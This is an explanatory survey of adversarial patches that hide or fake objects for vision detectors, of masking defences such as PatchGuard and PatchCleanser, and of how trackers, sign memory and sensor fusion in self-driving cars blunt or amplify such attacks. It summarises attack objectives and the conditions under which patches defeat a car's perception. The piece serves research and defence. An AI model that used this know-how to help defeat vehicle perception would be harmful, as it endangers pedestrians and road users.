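# Masking defences against adversarial patches in object detection, and what they mean for self-driving cars

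## Object detectors, adversarial patches and what a mask does

An adversarial patch is a limited region of an image whose pixels an attacker chooses freely to mislead a vision model. It is usually a printed pattern that an attacker can carry, wear or stick to a sign, and it can make a camera system overlook a person in plain view. Masking defences blank out parts of the image before the model decides, so that the patch loses its influence. Researchers first developed them for image classifiers, which give a whole picture one label, and then adapted them to object detectors, which have to find every pedestrian, car and sign in a scene. Self-driving cars rely on detectors, which have proved considerably harder to protect than classifiers.

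### What a detector reports

An object detector outputs a list of bounding boxes. Each box has four coordinates that define a rectangle in the image, a class label such as "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The list may be empty, or it may contain dozens of boxes for an image of a busy street.

The detector considers many more candidate boxes than appear in that list. YOLO v2, one of a family of fast detectors that process the image in a single pass, divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes per cell, or 1,805 candidates per frame. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes how the detector narrows these down. For each candidate, it multiplies the probability that the box contains any object (the objectness) by the probability of the most likely class, and drops the box if the product is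 below a confidence threshold. Non-max suppression then removes duplicates by keeping only the most confident box where several overlap heavily. Faster R-CNN, the other detector common in this literature, first proposes regions that might hold an object and then classifies each one, but it also scores its candidates and applies a cut-off. An attacker can therefore hide a pedestrian from either detector by pushing the score of every candidate box on that pedestrian below the threshold.

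Researchers grade a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes drawn by hand. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector reports a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 3,000 pixels and the total area is 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. With the common cut-off of 0.5, the box counts as correct if its label is also right. If the box is 20 pixels too far to the right, the IoU drops to 2,000/6,000, or 0.33, and the box counts as an error.

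A correct box is a true positive (TP), a reported box that fails the test is a false positive (FP), and a real object without a correct box is a false negative (FN). Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, TP/(TP+FP). Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, TP/(TP+FN). For example, a detector might return five boxes for an image with four pedestrians, with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, where the third and fifth boxes are wrong. At a threshold of 0.5, four boxes remain and three are correct, so precision is 3/4. One pedestrian has no correct box, so recall is also 3/4. At a threshold of 0.8, precision rises to 1 and recall falls to 1/2.

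Average precision (AP) averages precision over the levels of recall, so it doesn't require choosing a single threshold. In the example, precision is 1 when the detector finds the first and second pedestrians, 3/4 when it finds the third, and 0 for the fourth, which it never finds, so the AP is 0.69. Benchmarks interpolate differently, but all average precision over recall. AP@0.5 counts a box as correct only if its IoU is above 0.5, and mAP is the mean AP over all object classes.

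AP can understate the effect of an attack. If a patch lowers the confidence of the fourth box in the example from 0.60 to 0.20, a system that runs at a threshold of 0.5 misses that pedestrian and its recall falls to 1/2. AP only drops from 0.69 to 0.65, because the box is still further down the list. AP also depends on the lowest confidence at which boxes are counted. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) measured the same undefended YOLOv3 model at 55.4% mAP when they kept every box above 0.001, and at 40.9% when they kept only those above 0.5.

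### The patch as an attack

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, write the attacked image as

$$x' = x \odot r + x'' \odot (1 - r)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, an array of colour values between 0 and 1. The map $r$ has the same width and height, with a 0 at every pixel of the patch and a 1 everywhere else. The attacker's content is $x''$, which may take any values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker therefore replaces every pixel inside the patch and changes nothing outside it. The set of allowed maps $r$ limits how many patches there are, how large they are, what shape they have and where they sit. This set, together with the free choice of $x''$, is the threat model. A typical choice is one square that takes up 1% of the image, or about 42 by 42 pixels in a 416 by 416 image. The patch must also leave part of the object visible,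 since neither a person nor a program can detect an object that is completely hidden.

Most earlier adversarial examples were made under the opposite restriction. The attacker could alter every pixel, but only by amounts too small for a person to notice. This works on a stored file. On a street, the attacker would have to tint the sky, the road and every passer-by by exact amounts, or else control the data between the camera and the model. Eykholt and colleagues point out that such attacks tacitly assume this control. A patch only needs to be within the camera's view, and because it doesn't have to be invisible, its pattern can be strong enough to remain effective after printing.

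The history is short. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, introduced the attack for classifiers. They looked for the patch $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\right]$$

where $A$ pastes the patch into image $x$ at location $l$ after a transformation $t$ such as scaling or rotation, and $\hat{y}$ is the label the attacker wants. Since the average runs over random images, places and transformations, one pattern comes out that works almost anywhere. They printed it on a standard colour printer and laid it on a table beside a banana; the classifier's answer went from "banana" at 97% to "toaster" at 99%. Their explanation was that a classifier has to settle on the most salient item in the picture, and the patch is more salient than any real object. A detector, they expected, would simply report an extra toaster and leave the rest of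 the scene as it was.

They were right about that particular patch. *DPatch* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested it on Faster R-CNN, which still recognised everything else. The paper then trained a new patch to disrupt both the box positions and the class labels, and the detector's mAP fell from 75.10% to 0.98%. The result held only in digital images, and Lee and Kolter later found a serious flaw in it. The training didn't keep the patch's colour values within the permitted range, so no real picture could contain the patch. With the values kept in range, the DPatch method lowered YOLOv3's mAP only from 55.4% to 39.6%. A simpler objective, which maximised the detector's ordinary training error, lowered it to 13.8%, and the resulting patch also worked when printed on office paper and held in front of a webcam.

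Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, applied the attack to people, who vary far more in appearance than the stop signs used in earlier work. Their patch is a card of about 40 by 40 centimetres that a person holds in front of the body. When they pasted the patch digitally into test photographs, YOLOv2's recall fell to 26.46%, compared with 87.14% for a patch of random noise in the same place. They judged the printed card only by watching video footage, in which it seemed to work quite well as long as the person held it in the right position.

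Attacks lose some of their strength when a patch is printed and seen through a camera. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, cameras blur, and a pattern that fills a tenth of the frame at two metres is tiny at thirty. Attackers compensate by varying the patch's size, angle and brightness during training, and Thys and colleagues also penalised colours that a printer lacks and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Results vary widely. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) reports success rates of up to 92.4% at distances from 1 to 25 metres and at angles of up to 60 degrees to either side. By contrast, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) showed that signs made to fool a classifier did not impair YOLO or Faster R-CNN. In the drone test in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead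 Object Detection Models* (2022), a patch four feet square on the roof of a Jeep did not work as intended in any frame. A success rate from one of these papers therefore applies to one detector, one camera and one range of distances, and may not carry over to others.

Attacks on detectors also differ in their aims. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object that is there, which adds false negatives. An appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there, which adds false positives. A label-changing attack leaves the box in place but changes the class. Whether a patch hides an object or relabels it depends on which score the attacker trains it to lower. When Thys and colleagues trained a patch to lower only the "person" score, the detector tended to report another class instead, and recall only fell to 77.58%. Lowering the product of that score and objectness reduced recall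 to 39.31%, though one patch trained this way looked like a teddy bear to people and was classified as one by the detector. Lowering objectness alone reduced recall to 26.46%.

In *DetectorGuard*, Xiang and Mittal (2021) argue that defenders should deal with hiding attacks first. A self-driving car that mistakes another car for a pedestrian still draws a box around it and can still brake. Where the label matters, as with traffic signs, a second classifier can check the contents of the box, but if the box is missing, it has nothing to check. This is a good reason to put hiding attacks first, but it doesn't address phantom objects, and the certified defences for detectors in the sections below guard only against hiding.

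A patch's position matters as much as the attacker's aim. Xiang and colleagues call a patch an over-patch if any of its pixels lies inside the object's bounding box. It is a far-patch if its distance from the object exceeds 10% of the image's height vertically and 10% of its width horizontally, and a close-patch in every other position. A far-patch can affect detection because each feature deep inside a modern network draws on a large part of the image, called its receptive field. A sign on the pavement can therefore disturb the features the network uses to recognise somebody several metres away. The effect weakens with distance. Lee and Kolter had to enlarge their printed patch to suppress distant objects, and it failed against those detected with the highest confidence. The over-patch is the hardest case for a defender, partly because it hides part of the object as well as misleading the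 network.

### What covering the patch achieves

Let $m$ be a mask, a map with 0 at every pixel that the defender blanks out and 1 everywhere else. The detector then receives $x' \odot m$. If the mask covers the whole patch, $m$ is 0 wherever $r$ is 0, the attacker's term drops out, and what remains is

$$x' \odot m = x \odot m$$

The right-hand side does not contain $x''$. The detector receives the same masked picture it would have received without an attack, so nothing the attacker prints can change its prediction for that picture. The argument uses no property of the neural network, so it holds for any detector, including one that was not trained to resist attacks. This is why masking lends itself to proofs.

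The defender, however, does not know $r$. If the defender knew only that the patch measured 32 by 32 pixels (an example from Xiang and colleagues), they could try a mask of that size in every possible position, and one of those positions would be right. In an image of 416 by 416 pixels, that means 385 × 385 positions, or 148,225 runs of the detector for a single frame. A larger mask covers many possible patch positions at once and needs fewer runs, but it hides more of the scene and may well remove the pedestrian along with the patch. The defender must also combine the results without knowing which predictions to trust, because the attacker can still influence the prediction wherever a mask misses the patch or covers only part of it.

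Two families of defence have grown out of this. The first fixes a set of masks in advance, runs the model on every masked copy of the image, and combines the outputs by a rule that tolerates some corrupt ones. It does not need to locate the patch, but running the model on every copy takes more computing time. The second looks for the patch by its texture, by the unusual activity it causes inside the network, or with another network trained to spot patches, and then masks only the suspicious region. This is usually much faster and leaves most of the image intact, but it depends on finding the patch, and if the search relies on a neural network, an attacker can target that network too.

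### Proofs, measurements and informed attackers

The systematic family includes certified defences. A defence is certified for a given object if there is a proof that no attack within a stated threat model can make it miss that object. In terms of the formula, the output must contain a suitable box for every permitted $r$ and every $x''$. Definitions of a suitable box vary, and some require only a small overlap with the object. The main reported figure is certified recall, the share of real objects in a test set for which the proof holds. The proof requires the hand-drawn true boxes and a specified patch size, so researchers can compute certified recall in the laboratory, but a car on the road cannot check whether the proof holds for the pedestrian ahead.

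An empirical defence has no such proof. Its designers test it against a selection of patches, so the results depend on which patches they choose. The most important test is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the patch to get around it. For example, a defence that looks for rough texture becomes much less effective when the attacker trains the patch to be smooth. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared eleven defences and concluded that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing ones, though some resisted far better than others. A certified defence's proof already allows for an attacker who knows everything about the defence. But it doesn't cover attacks outside the threat model, such as a second patch or a larger one.

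Defenders of either kind also have to report clean performance, which is how well the protected model works on images without a patch, because nearly every image a car's cameras capture will have no patch. Robustness figures are harder to compare. Certified recall is a lower bound that no attack within the threat model can break, and recall under real attacks may well be higher. Measured recall is closer to an upper bound, since further attacks can only lower it. A defence with a certified recall of 40% is therefore not necessarily weaker than one with a measured recall of 80%.

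## What a hidden object does to a self-driving car

Recall and average precision measure how well a detector performs on single images. A car's camera often captures twenty images a second, and several other programs process the detector's output before the car brakes. Removing a pedestrian's box from one frame therefore doesn't by itself change how the car drives. To do that, a patch has to remove the box from many consecutive frames while braking would still help, and the car's other sensors must also miss the pedestrian.

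### From the camera frame to the brakes

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, divides the software of a self-driving car into three modules. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with their positions and movements. Planning predicts where those objects will go and chooses a path and a speed. Control converts the plan into steering, acceleration and braking. Each module relies on the output of the one before it, so if perception drops an object from the list, planning and control don't account for it.

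Suppose a car approaches a crossing at 35 mph while a pedestrian with a printed patch on their shirt steps off the kerb. The camera records the scene normally, but in some frames the detector returns no box for the pedestrian. The tracker, a program that links boxes from one frame to the next, can compensate by continuing to track the pedestrian for a while without a new box. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and radar, which uses radio waves, can also help because they respond to the pedestrian's body, whatever the pattern on the shirt. A detailed map could supply a stop sign that the camera missed, but it would not include the pedestrian.

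If all of these fail, later stages can do little to correct the mistake. The software predicts no path for an object that isn't on the list, and the planner treats the space as free. The car may still slow down for another reason, such as a vehicle in front. In a car with driver assistance, the driver may brake. Many cars also have an automatic emergency brake with its own sensors, but Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, cite a study in which such systems in popular models failed to prevent a crash 60% of the time.

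The car also has a deadline. At speed $v$ and a constant deceleration $a$, it needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop, before any allowance for computing time. At 35 mph, or 15.6 metres per second, that is about 20 metres with hard braking at 6 m/s², and 36 metres with gentler braking at 3.4 m/s². If the pedestrian reappears on the list inside that distance, the car will hit them, though more slowly. If the pedestrian was on the list well before it, the car is already braking. The attack succeeds or fails in the frames between the point where the detector could first have found the pedestrian and the last point where the car could have stopped.

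### How a tracker bridges missed frames

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes a kind of tracker that starts a track once the detector has found an object in $H$ consecutive frames and deletes the track once the detector has missed the object in $R$ consecutive frames. Until then, a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, extrapolates the object's position. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, uses $H = 4$ and $R = 6$. At 20 frames per second, six frames last 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 35 mph travels 4.7 metres.

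If a patch hides an already tracked pedestrian in half of all frames, independently from frame to frame, the probability that any particular six frames are all misses is $0.5^6$, or 1 in 64. The chance of at least one run of six misses in one second of driving is about 12%, so a tracker with $R = 6$ usually keeps the track. If the patch hides the pedestrian in 90% of frames, that chance rises to 97%, and the tracker gives almost no protection.

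That boundary shifts if the tracker keeps missed objects for longer. Wang and colleagues also tested $R = 40$, a setting from a research tracker, which keeps an object on the list through two seconds of misses. The patch that works in 90% of frames would then have only a 4% chance of erasing the pedestrian within three seconds, and even one that works in 98% would fail more than a third of the time. However, an object that really has gone may also stay on the list for two seconds, and the car may brake for it.

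All of this assumes that a track already exists. If the patch is in view from the start, the tracker first needs four detections in a row, which helps the attacker. The patch that hides the pedestrian in half of all frames has a 52% chance of preventing any track from starting in the first second, but a 12% chance of deleting an existing one. The 90% patch would prevent a track almost every time. The value of $R$ then makes no difference, because there is no track to keep. A long memory helps against a patch that takes effect late, for instance when a pedestrian turns to face the car, but does little against one that the camera sees from far away.

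These figures probably overstate how well the tracker performs. Consecutive frames look almost the same, so a detector that misses an object in one frame is likely to miss it in the next, and long gaps will be more common than they would be if misses were independent.

### Stop signs and pedestrians in simulation

Wang and colleagues were the first to measure how attacks of this kind affect a complete driving system. They printed full-size stop signs carrying earlier attacks, including those by Eykholt and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, and filmed them on a real road from 45 metres away down to 4. They used at least 400 frames for each band of distances to calculate how often each of four detectors found the sign. They then used these rates in a driving simulator, where the car ran a Kalman tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers. If a patch hid the sign in 60% of the frames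 at some distance, the simulator randomly dropped 60% of the detections at that distance.

The simulated car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. In the settings where it stopped properly for a clean sign, it also stopped for every patched one, under all five combinations of attack and detector. The most successful combination had hidden the sign in 71.2% of frames on average.

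That 71.2% means very little. It comes from the attack of Eykholt and colleagues on YOLOv2, and YOLOv2 couldn't find the clean sign beyond 20 metres either. By the same average, a sign with no patch would have scored about 66%. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 found the patched sign slightly more often than the clean one. The attack of Zhao and colleagues on YOLOv3 also fell short. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames. At that rate, the probability of six misses in a row is less than one in a million if the misses are independent.

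The same paper then presents patches designed for the range of distances that decides whether the car can stop. With these, the average violation rate rose from 0% to about 70%. The version for YOLOv5 made the car drive through the stop sign in all ten runs at 35 mph, in eight at 30 mph, and in only one at 25 mph, even after extra tuning. A slower car can brake closer to the sign, where the patch often failed. With $R = 40$ and hard braking at 35 mph, the new patch still caused a violation in every run, as one would expect if the tracker never started a track.

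The zero rate for the older attacks depends on hard braking and applies only to stop signs. When Wang and colleagues limited braking to 3.4 m/s², the old attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 20% of runs at 35 mph with Apollo's tracker settings, and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. At 6 m/s² it caused none with either. In simulations with a pedestrian, an existing attack printed on a T-shirt led to collisions in 47% of runs, and the redesigned version in 82%. The existing shirt's rate averaged 7% at 25 mph and 80% at 35 mph. All these percentages are rough because each setting had only ten runs, and the simulated car had no lidar or radar to fall back on. Still, the results show that laboratory rates can overstate the danger for one combination of object and speed while another remains dangerous.

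A car can also detect the vehicle ahead but misjudge how far away it is. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*. They used openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, which estimates the distance to the vehicle in front from camera images, and altered the pixels on that vehicle in recorded driving videos. When the vehicle was less than 20 metres away, the strongest attack added 34 metres to the estimate on average, while random noise added 0.3 metres. Beyond 20 metres, the strongest attack added about 8 metres. A car 15 metres behind another would therefore estimate a gap of almost 50 metres, and its cruise control might speed up.

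However, that experiment assumes a powerful attacker. Chen and colleagues changed the image digitally, frame by frame, which on the road would require access to the camera feed. They also didn't feed the wrong distances into a controller, so the results don't show whether the car would have recovered as the gap closed. Their attacks on stop sign detection with YOLOv8 had weaker and less consistent effects. Recall was 84% under an attack confined to the sign's surface and 89% under the method that had been most effective against distance estimation, whereas random noise lowered it to 63%. When a supposedly strong attack does less damage than noise, the more likely explanation is that the attack was poorly fitted, so the result is weak evidence that the detector is robust.

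### Commercial cars that remember signs

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested printed patches against four recent car models from best-selling brands in the United States. Some of the team had also worked on the simulations. The researchers drove the cars at 5 mph across the roof of a parking structure towards stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Because manufacturers keep their detection models secret, the researchers trained the patches on two public detectors and hoped that the effect would carry over. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

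The researchers tested 30 combinations of three attack methods, two public detectors and five pairings of car and sign, trying each combination three times. In 28 of them, the attack failed every time and the car displayed the sign. The other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on models other than the one used in training. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition, using altered speed-limit signs in real driving. The two results are compatible, because an attack can work every time on one product and have no effect on another.

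The researchers also found that three of the four cars store signs by location. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. The three cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds. They cleared a stop sign, or began to display a speed limit, only as they passed the place where the sign had stood. An ordinary tracker drops a hidden object within about three seconds.

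Such a memory makes hiding much harder. Let $m$ be the number of separate chances to memorise the sign during the approach, and $x$ the probability that the attack works at each one. A hiding attack has to work every time, and an appearing attack only once:

$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - (1 - x)^m$$

With $x = 0.5$ and five chances, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97% of the time. The number of chances is the distance over which the car can read the sign, divided by the distance the car travels while memorising it, so there are fewer chances at higher speeds. The full formula lets $x$ vary with distance. When Wang and colleagues applied it to measurements of older attacks in which the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6% for Eykholt and colleagues' patch and from 87.1% to 45.1% for Zhao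 and colleagues' patch.

The researchers suggest that this memory is one major reason why so few attacks worked on the commercial cars, but the evidence is mixed. The one car without such a memory withstood every attack, while a car with one failed to detect the stop sign in two of them, so differences between the detectors must explain at least part of the result. The low speed also helped. A 50-metre approach takes 22 seconds at 5 mph, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph, which gives the car more chances to detect the sign. The researchers judged success by a symbol on the dashboard, which doesn't establish whether the car would drive through a junction. The memory also works only for objects that stay in place, so it doesn't protect pedestrians.

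### Patches for unfamiliar detectors

Poor transfer from one detector to another was the main protection for those four cars, and attackers are working to improve transfer. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvAD, which trains one patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN at the same time to exploit weaknesses they share. The evaluation includes one detector not used in training, an older single-pass model called SSD.

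On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, SSD reached a mean average precision of 52.1% when Zhu and colleagues placed a plain white patch on each object, and 32.1% with the AdvAD patch. Both patches cover the same amount of the object, so the 20-point difference comes from the adversarial pattern itself. Faster R-CNN lost 16 points to the pattern, even though the patch was trained on that detector, so the effect clearly carried over to SSD. But an older method trained on YOLOv5 alone had already brought SSD down to 37.5%, so AdvAD improved on it by about 5 points.

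It is hard to say what this means for a car, because mean average precision doesn't measure how many frames in a row the detector misses an object, or at what distance, and the tracker's response depends on both. Zhu and colleagues also placed their patches on trucks in a driving simulator and photographed printed ones outdoors, but they report only example pictures from those tests, not success rates, and neither test included a tracker or planner. AdvAD is good evidence that an attacker can affect a detector they have never had access to, but whether such a patch would do better than 2 out of 30 on commercial cars is an open question.

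### When the car has other sensors

A printed patch changes the colours of a surface but not its shape. Cao and colleagues note that it therefore barely affects lidar, which measures shape. According to the same paper, the driverless systems of Waymo, Pony.ai and Baidu all combined several sensors in 2021. In such a car, a patch that defeats a camera-only system would also have to defeat lidar. How much lidar helps depends on how the car combines its sensors.

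In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and a final step matches their results. For example, it can project a lidar box into the camera image and treat it as the same object as a camera box if their IoU is high enough. The designer has to decide what to do with unmatched boxes. If the car keeps every object that either sensor reports, a patch on a pedestrian's shirt can't hide the pedestrian by fooling the camera alone, but false reports from either sensor also get through. Requiring both sensors to agree removes false reports that come from only one of them, but then a patch that fools the camera is enough to hide a real pedestrian. Real systems weigh each sensor's confidence, which puts them between these two extremes, and a third sensor can help settle disagreements.

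Early fusion combines the sensors' raw data or low-level features before a single network makes the decision. No explicit rule stops the camera data from overriding the lidar data. The network has learned from training data how much to rely on each sensor, and an attacker may be able to exploit that. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) showed that a patch affecting only the camera could make a model that combined camera and lidar miss the vehicle carrying the patch, even though lidar supplies most of the information about shape and distance.

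Models that combine camera and radar data can have a similar weakness. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, disturbed one sensor at a time in recorded driving data and measured the effect on five models, two for detecting objects and three for estimating distance. Moderate disturbances of the camera image severely damaged both tasks, while disturbances of the radar had smaller effects. The researchers attribute this to the models' heavy reliance on the dense detail in camera images, since radar returns only a sparse set of points. They used blur and lens distortion, which affect much of the image, so their numbers don't apply to patches. The result suggests, though, that a car with a working radar can still miss objects when its camera fails.

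An attacker can also target several sensors at once. Cao and colleagues changed the shape of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, so that both camera and lidar would miss them. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and a normal cone in none. They also printed an object and drove a lidar-equipped vehicle towards it, and the lidar missed it in 107 of 108 frames. They tested camera and lidar together only in a miniature set-up, where both missed the object at 85–90% of the positions tested. The attack assumes full knowledge of the car's software, although the objects also worked about 75% of the time on fusion software they weren't made for. Because the attack relies on shape, someone has to put a specially made object on the road and can't just use a sticker or a T-shirt.

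Few studies have examined how common such weaknesses are. Only 6 of the 48 studies covered by Khan and colleagues attack the fusion step itself, and most of the 48 ran their tests on stored data or in simulators. Many papers that demonstrate an attack on one sensor recommend fusion as the remedy, usually without evidence that it would have stopped the attack.

### Phantom objects and needless braking

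The mechanisms that protect against hidden objects can also sustain a phantom one, because the tracker fills in its missing frames just as it would for a real person. With Apollo's settings, a phantom pedestrian that appears in half of all frames has a 48% chance of starting a track within a second. After that, the gaps between its appearances have only a 12% chance of ending the track in each further second.

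When a car remembers the signs it has detected, hiding a sign is less likely to succeed than making a false one appear. Zhao and colleagues had published both kinds of attack, and hiding was the more successful when measured frame by frame. Wang and colleagues recalculated both success rates for a car that remembers signs. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, hiding succeeded 45.1% of the time and appearing 87.6%. On models unfamiliar to the attacker, the figures were 12.4% and 64.2%. These figures are calculated from measured detection rates, since the tests on the four commercial cars covered only hiding.

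A false stop sign or obstacle can make a car brake hard on an open road. Cao and colleagues point out that even a successful emergency stop doesn't prevent a collision from behind if the following driver reacts too late. The danger is therefore much greater on a busy motorway than on an empty street. Lidar can expose a printed phantom, because a picture of a pedestrian is flat, but only if the car requires the camera and lidar to agree. Khan and colleagues simulated an attack that gets past this check by aiming an infrared laser at the camera and sending false signals to the lidar, so that both detected the same object.

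Xiang and Mittal argue for dealing with hiding attacks first because of their consequences. This argument still holds for pedestrians, since hitting someone is worse than stopping when no one is there. For traffic signs, it is less clear which error is worse. If a car stores the signs it detects, a false sign needs to fool the detector only once, and the car then acts on it until it has driven past.

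## How masking protects an image classifier

A classifier gives each image a single label, so it is easy to compare its outputs on several masked copies of an image. The copy whose mask hides the patch usually gets the right label, but the defender doesn't know which copy this is, and the attacker may control the labels of all the others.

### Minority Reports: raising an alarm

McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Reports Defense*, slide a grey square across the image and classify the picture at every position. Their simplest test images are handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. Against a patch of 5 by 5 pixels they use a mask of 7 by 7 and move it one pixel at a time, which gives 22 positions along each axis and 484 predictions. Because the mask is two pixels wider than the patch, a block of 3 by 3 neighbouring positions hides the patch completely. (In the very corner of the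 image only one of the 484 positions does, so the argument strictly needs extra masks that extend past the border.)

On a clean image, nearly all predictions agree. Under attack, most of them may show the attacker's label, but the 3 by 3 block of predictions made with the patch hidden should still show the true one. The defence therefore examines every 3 by 3 block. A block votes for a label if all nine predictions agree on it, and otherwise abstains. If the votes include two different labels, the defence raises an alarm. A false label therefore either gets a vote and triggers the alarm, or gets no votes and has no effect.

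The defence can therefore certify an image if every block of the clean image votes for the correct label. Wherever an attacker places the patch, at least one block is unaffected and still votes correctly, so the defence either returns the correct label or raises an alarm. The full version is more lenient, because it drops the lowest of the nine confidence values in each block, averages the rest, and counts a vote if the average exceeds a threshold.

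That threshold sets a balance between avoiding false alarms and security. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, one setting classified 92.4% of clean images correctly without a false alarm and certified 43.8%. Another certified 77.6%, but its clean accuracy was only 78.8%.

The main weakness is the alarm. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, point out that an attacker can trigger it every time, and a car without a human driver has nobody to take over. A better voting rule wouldn't fix this. Suppose masks that hide position A give "stop", masks that hide position B give "yield", and the rest give "speed limit". The picture could show a stop sign with a patch at A or a yield sign with a patch at B. If the attacker can control every label except those from masks that hide the patch, the labels alone aren't enough to tell which.

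### PatchGuard: limiting how far a patch reaches

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) recovers a label by masking features inside the network instead of pixels. Many classifiers compute a grid of features, each of which supplies some evidence for every class, and then add up or average the evidence. In ResNet-50, a standard network, each feature has a receptive field of 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the usual input image of 224 by 224, so even a small patch can affect most of the grid. When the researchers attacked this network with a patch on 3% of the pixels, the share of features that favoured a wrong class rose from 59.9% to 84.4%. The network misclassified 99.9% of the images, partly because the patch produced a few extremely large values that dominated the total.

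PatchGuard uses networks with much smaller receptive fields. Let $p$ be the width of the patch, $r$ the width of a receptive field, and $s$ the distance between neighbouring fields, all in pixels. A field overlaps the patch only if its left edge lies at one of $p + r - 1$ consecutive positions. Since the fields start $s$ pixels apart, the patch can corrupt at most

$$w = \left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

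features along each axis. With a 32-pixel patch, a 17-pixel field and a spacing of 8 pixels, $w$ is 6. The patch then reaches at most 36 features out of 676 in an image of 224 by 224.

For each class, the defence finds the window of $w$ by $w$ features with the most evidence for that class, deletes it, and adds up the remaining evidence. It then predicts the class with the highest total. Suppose the attacker puts an amount $e$ of evidence for "speed limit" inside the corrupted window, and the rest of the image supplies $t$. The deleted window has the most evidence for "speed limit", so it contains at least $e$, and the remaining total is at most $t + e - e = t$, however large the attacker makes $e$.

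The correct class can lose the evidence where the patch sits, and can lose more when the defence deletes that class's strongest remaining window. The defence certifies the image if the correct class's remaining evidence still exceeds every other class's $t$ for every possible patch position. It sets negative evidence to zero beforehand, because the attacker could otherwise use it to lower the correct class's total without limit.

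PatchGuard needs only one pass through the network, but each feature draws on just a fragment of the picture. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, its best version reached 54.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. Certified accuracy, the classifier's counterpart to certified recall, is the share of test images with a provably correct label. Ordinary networks already exceeded 80% on clean images, so a user who switched to PatchGuard would have lost more than 25 percentage points of clean accuracy.

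### PatchCleanser: two rounds of masks

PatchCleanser returns to masking pixels, so it works with any classifier. It needs far fewer masks than Minority Reports because its masks are larger and further apart. For every patch position the threat model allows, at least one mask in the set must hide the whole patch. PatchCleanser calls such a set *$\mathcal{R}$-covering*, where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of allowed patch regions.

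Consider one axis of an image $n$ pixels wide, with a patch of width $p$ and a budget of $k$ masks. The patch can start at $n - p + 1$ positions, so each mask has to deal with about a $k$-th of them. The distance $s$ between masks and the mask width $m$ are therefore

$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n - p + 1}{k} \right\rceil \qquad m = p + s - 1$$

For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six masks per axis, $s = \lceil 193/6 \rceil = 33$ and $m = 32 + 33 - 1 = 64$. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last one moved back so that it ends at the edge. The first mask hides any patch that starts between pixels 0 and 32, the second any that starts between 33 and 65, and so on. In two dimensions this gives 36 square masks, and at least one of them hides the patch at each of its 37,249 possible positions. Each mask covers about 8% of the image.

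In the first round, the defence classifies all 36 masked copies. If the labels agree, it returns that label and stops. Otherwise, it runs a second round for each mask whose copy received a label other than the most frequent one. It keeps that mask in place, adds each of the 36 masks in turn, and classifies the results. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label and stops. If they don't, it tries the next such mask. If no mask passes this test, it returns the most frequent label from the first round.

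The classifier will usually label all 36 masked copies of a clean stop sign photograph "stop", and the defence finishes after those 36 runs. If one mask covers most of the lettering, the classifier may label that copy "yield" and the other 35 "stop". The defence then adds a second mask to the "yield" copy, trying each of the 36 positions in turn. If any second mask changes the label back to "stop", the defence returns "stop". If the label remains "yield" under all 36, the defence returns "yield", and the clean image counts as an error.

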